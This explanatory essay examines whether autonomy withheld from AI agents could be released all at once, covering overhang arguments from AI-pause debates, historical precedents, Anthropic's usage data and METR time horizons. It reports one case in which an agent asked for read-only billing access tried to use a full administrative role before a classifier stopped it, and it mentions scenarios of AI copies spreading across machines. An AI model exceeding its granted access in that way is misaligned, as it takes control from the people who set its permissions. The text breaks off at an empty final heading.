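# Could AI Agent Autonomy That Developers Withhold Be Released All at Once?

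## What is an overhang, and what does it mean to withhold autonomy from an AI agent?

In debates about artificial intelligence, an overhang is a gap, which could close quickly, between what people could do with the means they already have and what they are doing. It has three parts: a growing stock of potential, a restraint that keeps people from using it, and a release that quickly brings it into use.

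Companies that build and use AI agents, systems that can act as well as answer, often let them do less on their own than they could manage. This unused capacity might be an overhang that a change of policy or settings could release. It might also be an ordinary safety margin that nobody will ever use up.

The standard case is hardware overhang, in which computing power grows while something holds AI development back, so that later systems can use much more of it at once. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a case where only the software is lacking. Enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone writes the first one, so there would probably be many such systems almost immediately.

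LessWrong's *computing overhang* uses the word differently, for a situation in which new algorithms suddenly exploit existing machines far better. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Usage varies so much that *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post on the term, advises people to avoid it or define it every time. The version that applies best to agents comes from the argument about pausing AI development. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable "if they wanted to and were allowed to". Under this definition, someone's decision holds capability back, whereas in the 2018 version the limit was that the software did not exist yet. Withholding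 autonomy from an agent is also a decision, and whoever made it could reverse it at any time.

### Capability and autonomy

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Developers can rewrite the scaffold without retraining the model, which is one reason the same model can be closely supervised in one product and nearly unattended in another.

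Capability is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmark tasks. Autonomy is a separate property, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They grade it by the role that remains for the user. In their example, the model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and so is the user's request for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

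A user acting as an operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator shares the planning by editing the agent's draft plan, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis, and can take back any task midway. A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work over a long stretch. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, lacks a password, or reaches a consequential step that needs a signature. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

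The model does not improve between the first role and the last. This illustrates the main claim of the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and that it does not follow automatically from capability. The claim is right, but capability still limits that choice, because leaving an agent alone does not make it able to finish a task that is beyond it.

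In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and four colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate each agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The permission rating can't exceed the capability rating. One of their two deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and run a whole repair from a general instruction (level 4), but a person has to supervise it and approve consequential steps (level 3), because refilling missing data without controls can corrupt the systems that depend on that data. The other helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

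Both systems are one level below their ceiling, which shows that firms limit agents' autonomy on purpose. But there are only two agents, and the company rated them itself, so these cases are weak evidence of how common or how wide the gap is.

### Latent, permitted, exercised and withheld autonomy

Latent autonomy is the most independent work an agent could do, at a stated level of reliability, if nobody restricted it. The definition needs a level of reliability because the same agent can take on long jobs alone if half of them may fail, but only short ones if nearly all must succeed. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

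Feng and colleagues sketch another test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the required success rate, a user can approve or reject its actions. If it still fails, the user can also give advice, and so on down the roles until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. Such tests would reveal more about autonomy than current practice does. Most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and metrics.

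Permitted autonomy is how independently developers, customers and settings allow an agent to act. Exercised autonomy is how independently agents act when people use them. Withheld autonomy is latent autonomy minus permitted autonomy, or the independence that someone has chosen not to allow.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows all four. At the start of 2026, it ran the model Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic cites an estimate of the model's latent autonomy by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Permitted autonomy was much narrower under the default settings, which required approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls these settings "purposefully conservative". If a developer asked the agent to fix a failing test, it could read the code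 and work out the fix, but had to stop for approval before the first edit.

Exercised autonomy is what the agent actually went on to do. Perhaps she approved the edit, let the tests run, and interrupted when the agent turned to a file she wanted left alone. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Withheld autonomy is the work the agent could have done by itself, to whatever standard she needed, if the settings had not required her involvement at each step.

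An agent can also exercise more autonomy than anyone permitted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check stopped it from acting well outside its permission.

Formal permissions can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something harmful after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but with so many approved, the approval requirement may withhold less autonomy than the settings suggest.

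Write L, P and E for latent, permitted and exercised autonomy, and the whole gap splits in two:

$$L - E = (L - P) + (P - E)$$

The first bracket is withheld autonomy, and the second is unused permission. Anthropic introduced the term "deployment overhang" in February 2026 for the left-hand side, the distance between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. The subtraction is figurative, since a task length and a list of allowed commands have no common unit. The paired scales at ExxonMobil come closest to one, but they are coarse. Separating the two brackets is still useful because different people control them.

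### Four places where people hold autonomy back

A developer can keep a model inside the company, so that its own staff work with a more capable system than anyone outside can use. The difference between the two systems is the internal-public gap. Outsiders who test only the public model will underestimate latent autonomy, which can also keep growing under this kind of restraint. AI Impacts distinguishes stopping training from stopping only deployment, and notes that labs which learn from training can keep finding out how to build more powerful models while deployment is paused. A developer can no longer keep a model internal once it releases open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

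A developer can also release a model but restrict some of its functions. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, older models such as Opus 4.5 cannot run in auto mode, Anthropic can switch it off from its own servers, and an administrator can remove it for a whole organisation. Even in auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an external destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command by hand. Customers restrict functions too. ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant, for example, does not act on physical or production systems. Feng and colleagues would call some of these restrictions limits on agency, meaning what an agent's tools let it do, and reserve "autonomy" for how far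 it acts without the user. Both kinds of limit have much the same effect on how much work an agent can finish alone.

Default settings that require approval are the third place, and the one that has changed most visibly. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions extend this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, so a default applies to people who have never chosen a setting, and most software has a great many such users. Settings can also loosen a restraint that may seem to belong to the model. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is ambiguous, and auto mode nudges it to keep working without asking. The habit of asking is still a developer's restraint, because the developer trained it into the model and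 can loosen it.

The fourth place is the users' own caution. A developer who is allowed to use auto mode may stay in manual mode because she doesn't yet trust the tool or doesn't care to switch. This is slow adoption rather than withholding, and Anthropic found that people let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gain experience with it.

Only the first three are withholding by a deployer, whether that is the developer or a customer that runs the agent. Slow adoption often goes by the same name, and Anthropic's "deployment overhang" includes it, but it ends one person at a time, as each becomes less cautious. A deployer's decision can change what thousands of users' agents may do on the same day.

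The third place, the product's defaults, is hard to separate from the fourth, the user's own choices. In a terminal, a user can leave manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab. If she doesn't know that, the default is limiting the agent, but if she knows and stays in manual mode, the limit is her choice. Anthropic's usage data combine the two cases, and the company acknowledges that some of the change as users gain experience may reflect how it designed the product.

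Deployers are also not always free to give an agent more autonomy. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, requires demonstrated technical support; permission under law, contract and internal policy; and a decision by someone accountable for the remaining risk. Meeting one of these requirements does not establish that the others are met. A hospital or bank may have to restrict an agent because of a contract or statute, in which case its management could not lift the restriction just by changing its mind.

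Withheld autonomy is thus not yet an overhang. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, argues that medical systems succeed on benchmarks of capabilities "they will never be permitted to exercise". If "never" is right, the clinic has a stock and a restraint and no release. AI Impacts reasons the same way about limits on computing power: if a limit lasts and nobody can evade it, what labs would do without it does not matter. A sudden and harmful release of agent autonomy needs four premises, in this order:

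1. The potential grows while the restraint lasts.
2. People can put that potential to use quickly once they are free to.
3. The restraint ends all at once.
4. A jump is worse than a steady rise to the same level.

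## How does the overhang argument run for a pause in AI development, and does history support it?

The worry behind these premises was originally about hardware and had nothing to do with a pause. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast, made in various forms by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The reasoning was that cheap computers would overtake the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two.

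They doubted that more hardware would lead to the needed software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress was limited by a shortage of ideas, which come slowly however many people look for them. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

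How suddenly AI arrives then depends on whether hardware or software is scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no machines to spare for extra copies, and the supply of hardware will limit further growth. If software is scarce, there will be a surplus of machines when the first AI arrives, which Sandberg was already calling a hardware overhang. He concluded that an early arrival would be fairly smooth and a late one sharp.

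Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, also expected that software-limited AI might run much faster than human speed from the start. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described how copies of such an AI could spread across existing machines until they outnumbered people.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, gave hardware overhang as one reason to expect AI to advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objected that researchers with a promising system would already be running it on about the best hardware they could get. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a session of an online reading group on the book, thought any hardware surplus was a one-off and had probably already gone. Both objections work well if progress is gradual enough for people to recognise a promising system, but they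 are weaker against an unexpected breakthrough.

Sandberg considered two remedies for a situation in which missing software is the only restraint. One was to slow Moore's law, the steady growth in what chips can do, though he asked who would want that. The other was to remove the software limits sooner, before surplus hardware piled up, which he presumed would be very hard.

The second remedy resembles a later argument for haste. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe and reject it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to this argument, if the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's computers, no single discovery can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, so it is safer to build them as early as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Sam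 Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that this was his reason for moving fast. They call it hollow because he then rushed to build far more hardware. As opponents of the argument, they may not be impartial, and chips that a lab uses immediately are not surplus. But it is hard to see why someone who feared a growing stock of hardware would hurry to enlarge it.

Opponents of a moratorium used the argument too. In a passage from *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes, Belrose (2023) writes that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues through a pause, better hardware alone will make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause is then lifted all at once, developers can immediately train much stronger models at lower cost. PauseAI,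 which campaigns for a pause, calls this a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that it won't happen. It would also extend the pause to relevant improvements in computing.

In a pause, a rule holds AI back, and the release comes when the rule is repealed. Unlike a discovery, a rule can be phased in, and most of the disagreement about pauses comes from that difference.

### The four premises in full

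In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger gives a simple case for testing the premises. He imagines a ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ends completely.

An overhang can form only if chips keep getting better or cheaper during those five years. This is the first premise, that potential grows while the restraint lasts. If it is false, labs restart with roughly the resources they had when they stopped, and the ban has only delayed AI by five years.

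The second premise is that labs can quickly turn the better chips into better AI. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that resumes work catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, the lab continues at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. He expects the truth to lie somewhere in between, but says he doesn't know where.

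It helps to separate how much ground labs recover from how long they take to do it. Suppose the pause lasts T years, and labs then recover a share k of the lost ground over d years. In those d years they make their ordinary progress and also the kT years' worth that they recover, so they move faster than normal by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{kT}{d}$$

If labs make up all the progress lost in a five-year pause within one year, progress that year is six times the normal rate. If they make up half of it over five years, progress is 1.5 times the normal rate, which few people would call a jump. So the second premise can fail even when the stock is large and labs eventually use all of it.

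Stein-Perlman gives reasons to think k is well below 1. Labs learn by doing, so a training run of 10^28 operations goes better for a lab that did one a tenth as large the year before. AI progress also leads to more progress by bringing in revenue, investment, recruits, data and tools that speed up research, and a paused lab gets less of these.

The third premise, that the restraint ends all at once, depends on politics. A ceiling on training could lapse on a fixed date or when some condition is met. A government could repeal it because the political mood changed or a foreign rival alarmed it, or a court could strike it down. Labs might also evade it, which would have the same effect as repeal. If the ceiling instead rises in steps, labs use up the stock gradually, and growth exceeds the old trend without a single leap. Stein-Perlman advises anyone designing a ceiling to plan for what comes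 after it, such as a gradual rise or a system of safety audits.

The fourth premise is that a sudden leap in AI capabilities would be worse than steady progress to the same level. If the other premises hold but this one doesn't, the overhang is real but harmless. Stein-Perlman thinks a leap would be worse, because safety researchers learn most from models that are close to dangerous, and a leap would give them less time with those models. Governments, standard-setters and auditors would also have less time to prepare. The same may not be true of agents that suddenly gain more freedom, since their developers may already have studied the models for months.

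The 2010 argument needed little evidence for two of these premises. Software can be copied in minutes, so its owners could use spare machines at once, and a discovery happens on a particular day. In the pause version, somebody still has to design and train the better model, and a legislature or regulator has to lift the pause all at once. Both premises could still hold, but they need evidence.

### Heninger's search for precedents

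Heninger looked for that evidence in other technologies. He wanted cases with a clear trend, then a halt, then growth fast enough to return to the trend. The halt had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, because a stall caused by technical difficulties is a poor guide to what a ban would do. An important input, such as engines for cars or chips for AI, also had to keep improving during the halt.

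He went through the Performance Curve Database, a Santa Fe Institute collection with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time. He added 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress, for several hundred graphs in all. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again, and he summarized his overall result as "No."

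Land speed records came closest to fitting the overhang argument. The record rose until 1939 and then stopped, because the Second World War drew industry into other work. Engines kept improving, and the war led to jet engines for aircraft. The record rose again in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Two years of extremely rapid gains followed, but they did not quite return the record to its pre-war trend, and progress then paused again.

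This looks like a slow overhang, since the jet cars came 18 years after the war ended. Drivers were held back for much of that time because private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Money was also short, since even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that with a more important technology, someone would have built the jet car earlier and the curve would have been smoother.

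Among the historical cases, the capacity of optical cables best fits the pattern an overhang would produce. It climbed, stalled, and then jumped back to its earlier trend. But the stall came from the technology itself, not from an outside restraint. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one significant design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators progressed in similar bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits.

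Prohibition is a closer parallel to a pause, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. Industrial methods improved a great deal during the ban, and foreign producers kept working, so American brewers and distillers might have restarted with much lower costs. Heninger could find no usable cost figures, so he looked at consumption. It was lower after Prohibition than before, which he took as a sign that costs had not dropped sharply. This is weak evidence, because people drink more or less for many reasons besides the cost of production.

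The ban on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, ended only in part. The US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary halt on all such experiments in 1974, and the Asilomar conference replaced it in 1975 with strict guidelines that still prohibited some kinds of work. Regulators have since relaxed some of those rules, but the field remains more restricted than it was before 1974. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett cites other bans that are still in place, on above-ground nuclear tests (a moratorium from 1958 and a treaty from 1963), human cloning, and heritable gene editing. He thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift them, unless they become impossible to enforce.

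Heninger's last case is American nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels. None of them predicts the millionfold cut that a full overhang would imply, with costs falling to where the old trend would have taken them by now. That trend rests on only four years of data, though, and Heninger doubts that it would have lasted. A reader replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have mostly not built. Even this reader expected slow growth at first after deregulation, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories.

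Heninger searched several hundred graphs, but the cases that matter here are technologies that an outside force stopped while their inputs kept improving, and he describes only a handful of those. His search is good evidence that overhangs are not a routine part of technological history. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after a long and complete ban on something valuable, because there have been so few such bans.

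Readers pressed a naval case hardest. The Washington Naval Conference of the early 1920s limited the building of battleships, and the treaty system collapsed in 1936. By one reader's count, which gave small escort carriers less weight than full-sized ones, the US Navy's aircraft carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so the new carriers were also far more useful than carriers built in the 1920s would have been.

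Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval-history writer then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. Better data might not settle the matter, because the United States built carriers for the war and would have built many after 1941 with or without an earlier treaty. The treaty years are more informative about how restraints end. Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan walked out, so the limits weakened for years before they lapsed.

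### Why so few precedents?

Heninger offers three explanations, and calls them speculative. The first is that bans are rarely lifted completely. Legislators have more reason to pass rules than to repeal them. When a temporary ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that won it still exists and now has the advantage of defending the status quo, while the industry that would fight it has lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, new rules often keep part of it, as happened with recombinant DNA.

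The second factor is fading hype. A young technology often depends on its promise to attract support, and a ban gives investors and students a reason to put their money and careers elsewhere. Venture capital might return quickly once the ban ends, but skilled people take longer to come back. So even if better chips are available by then, a lab may lack the funds and staff to exploit them.

The third is that demand for the input falls. Very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so jet engines improved regardless of land speed records. AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips, so if they stop buying, chipmakers have less reason to invest in better ones.

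*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023 and posted later, extends this third point. It argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms and the surrounding infrastructure, including concentrations of skilled people. Many of the remaining steps also have to happen in order, so labs might need nearly as long to complete them after a pause as they would have without one.

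Readers of the essay objected that computing power has many other buyers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, first sold graphics cards to video-game players. Companies would also still need chips to run their existing AI models, even if nobody trained a new one. One reader estimated the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing per dollar. Equal gains in algorithms would raise that to 4,096 times, and doubling budgets every year would make the largest training run about 32,000 times its former size.

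Those figures are generous, because they assume a new chip generation every year and apply a fourfold gain in running models to a conclusion about training them. At Belrose's rate of doubling, hardware would become only about 2.3 times better in the same three years. So two people who both believe in the overhang disagree almost 30-fold about how much the chips alone would add to it. The essay's reply in the discussion was that Nvidia surely plans its production around expected demand, and would not carry on unchanged if its largest customers stopped buying.

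They also disagreed about the 2023 chip shortage. The essay treats it as strong evidence against a jump, on the grounds that manufacturers who expand cautiously in a boom would be even more cautious in a pause. A reader thought a shortage should point the other way. It is probably weak evidence for either side, since there was no pause at the time.

The breadth of the pause matters more. Another reader accepted that a halt to all AI research would hold back the inputs to AI progress, but considered one unrealistic. A cap on only the largest training runs would leave algorithms and chips improving almost as fast as before, and this reader thought it would preserve about 90% of the overhang problem. Whatever the exact percentage, that seems right in direction, because a narrower restraint does less to slow the progress that builds up an overhang.

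Withholding autonomy from agents is a still narrower restraint. Developers who make their agents ask for approval keep training models, selling products and ordering chips, so neither fading hype nor falling demand would do much to shrink the stock. Of Heninger's three explanations, only the one that restraints end slowly and partially applies easily to this case.

### What an overhang would have to outweigh

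People who mention overhang in an argument about pausing may mean quite different things by it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates four claims:

1. A pause does more harm than good, because of the overhang it creates.
2. A pause does some good, but less than it seems to.
3. Campaigning for a pause is a mistake, because it would bring bad publicity or something similar.
4. Campaigning for a pause is a mistake, because the effort would achieve more elsewhere.

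An overhang of any size lends some support to the second claim. The first claim requires much more, because the harm from faster progress afterwards must exceed the benefit of the delay. The essay treats the delay as a pause's first-order effect and the overhang as a second-order one, and argues that people should presume the delay matters more until someone shows otherwise. That presumption is a reasonable starting point, but it only assigns the burden of proof.

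Its main example uses a scale of capability from 0 to 10. AI either gains one point a year for ten years, or stays at 0 for nine years and gains all ten points in the tenth. The steady path looks safer because researchers spend years with increasingly powerful models, but only if danger begins at 10 and not at 7 or 2, the final year of the other path really would bring all ten points, and researchers learn something from the weaker models that still applies to the dangerous ones.

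Even if the third assumption holds, the overhang argument has a timing problem. Many who fear an overhang believe that most progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, will come in a short final stretch, perhaps a couple of years, before AI exceeds human ability. A pause shortens that stretch only if labs use up the overhang in less time than the stretch would have lasted, which means within months or a year at most. According to the essay, this is unlikely because labs would have to rebuild so many inputs. This objection is weaker when the restraint has left those inputs intact.

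Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the fourth premise. They argue that progress may not be steady even if nobody pauses, because intelligence seems to have thresholds. The rise from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for those living through it, but too quick by evolutionary standards for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computers might be just clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could follow soon after. They think there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

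They add that training itself leaves an overhang. Developers need far more hardware to train a model than to run one copy of it, so when training ends they can run many copies on the same machines. A reader's comment under Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8. On those numbers, the training hardware could run 1,250 copies on the day training finished, even if there had been no pause.

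This is a strong objection to racing ahead in the name of safety, because keeping labs' hardware fully in use would not prevent the jump. The evidence for thresholds is mostly an analogy with evolution, which, unlike AI development, had no engineers watching for them. But if thresholds exist, they also make it riskier to lift a restraint all at once, because a system that gains several years' worth of ability in a few months could cross one before anyone had studied the models just below it.

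## How much more autonomy could today's agents handle than they are given?

All four premises depend on agents being able to handle more autonomy than they are given. The main evidence that they can is Anthropic's February 2026 study of this gap, called deployment overhang. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) that customers' agents made through its public API, which developers use to build on Claude. The API data cover many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could only examine actions individually because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session.

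For privacy reasons, staff could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude judged how complex each task was, how risky each action was, and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these judgments by hand. When Claude had labeled an action as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was, so the figures for human oversight are upper bounds.

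The main measure in Claude Code was the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat from mid-January.

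People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. If so, auto-approval changes how people supervise, and its rise overstates how much supervision they have given up.

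On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. People were involved less often when the goal was complex (67% of calls) than when it was minimal (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

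### Do longer turns reveal an overhang?

Anthropic argues that if better models were the only reason for longer turns, the length should have jumped whenever a new model came out. It rose smoothly instead, so trust, more ambitious requests or product improvements must have contributed. That means users were getting more independent work out of models they already had, so those models could have done more all along. Among its own staff, Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

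The smooth rise is weak evidence. People probably need weeks to learn what a new model can do, and the chart shows a seven-day average, so even a large gain in capability could look gradual. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, in the middle of the rise. The newsletter Latent Space also read the chart as rebounding in February with the release of Opus 4.6, which would mean there was a jump at a model release. The staff result has a similar problem, since the models also improved between August and December, and that could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions.

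Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks this may have helped shorten the longest turns. The same agents can therefore appear less autonomous when many beginners start using them.

Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. Turns are shorter when a model is faster or splits work among several subagents at once, and longer when an agent hangs. Slow, hanging or excessive work was the reason for 17% of user interruptions, so some long turns probably show an agent in trouble. Short turns are often all the user wanted, so a 20-second answer to a small question doesn't show that the agent was held back. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, cites earlier research in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went.

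Anthropic supplied these numbers, and it also sells agents, so it benefits if customers conclude that they could trust agents with more. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that data on real-world use are concentrated in a handful of labs. It let three outside groups design their own studies, but it still ran the data collection for them.

### Why five hours and 42 minutes are not comparable

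Anthropic compared its 99.9th percentile turn length, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It warned that the two measures are not directly comparable, so the difference between them does not measure the overhang. Anthropic still took them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than they can handle.

METR's figure describes how hard a task is. The organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. It then runs the agent on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

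$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% time horizon is *h*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula does not include how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, a task that takes a person five hours takes the agent about 75 minutes, and a 42-minute turn covers nearly three hours of human work. The apparent gap then shrinks from sevenfold to less than twofold. The factor of four is only an illustration, and the speed varies a lot between tasks, but any reasonable factor removes much of the apparent gap.

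Reliability removes more. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Anyone who needs four successes out of five therefore loses about nine-tenths of the headline figure. From the same curve, the horizon at success rate *p* is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The two published values imply a β of about 0.58, which would put the 90% horizon at around 7 minutes. The 7 minutes is an extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure high reliability accurately. The 27 minutes may be somewhat low, because METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had generally lowered its 80% horizons.

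How much autonomy Opus 4.5 could handle depends on the consequences of failure. If a test suite catches every mistake, a developer can let the agent try a five-hour task and discard failed attempts. If the agent is changing a live database, even the 80% figure overstates how much autonomy it could handle.

An agent with a 50% success rate overall can still be reliable on some tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell these tasks apart in advance can safely delegate more than they could by relying on the average success rate. This is one good reason for experienced users to require approval less often and interrupt more selectively.

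METR's tasks are easier to hand over than most real work because they are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Anthropic's figures, by contrast, include small questions that nobody would put in a benchmark. Neither source measures latent autonomy on users' actual tasks.

### Longer horizons, larger errors

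Newer models have much longer horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours on the new set, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, based on METR's data file as of October 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was a little over one hour, so requiring 80% reliability again shortens the horizon by about nine-tenths.

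On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This was still the last update in the log when Metavert looked in October.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that the models have nearly outgrown the test. The set has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is very little data at the far end of the curve and a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few optimisation tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

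The human times are noisy too. For tasks that no professional completed under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and by its own analysis 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high. Correcting for this might reduce recent 50% horizons by about 30%, though the analysis is consistent with any reduction from 0 to 60%.

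Even the shape of the fitted curve affects the estimates. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its actual performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. In the real data, a few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve too shallow. The 50% figure, which gets most of the attention, is therefore probably too high, and the 80% figure somewhat too low.

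### What users have done since February

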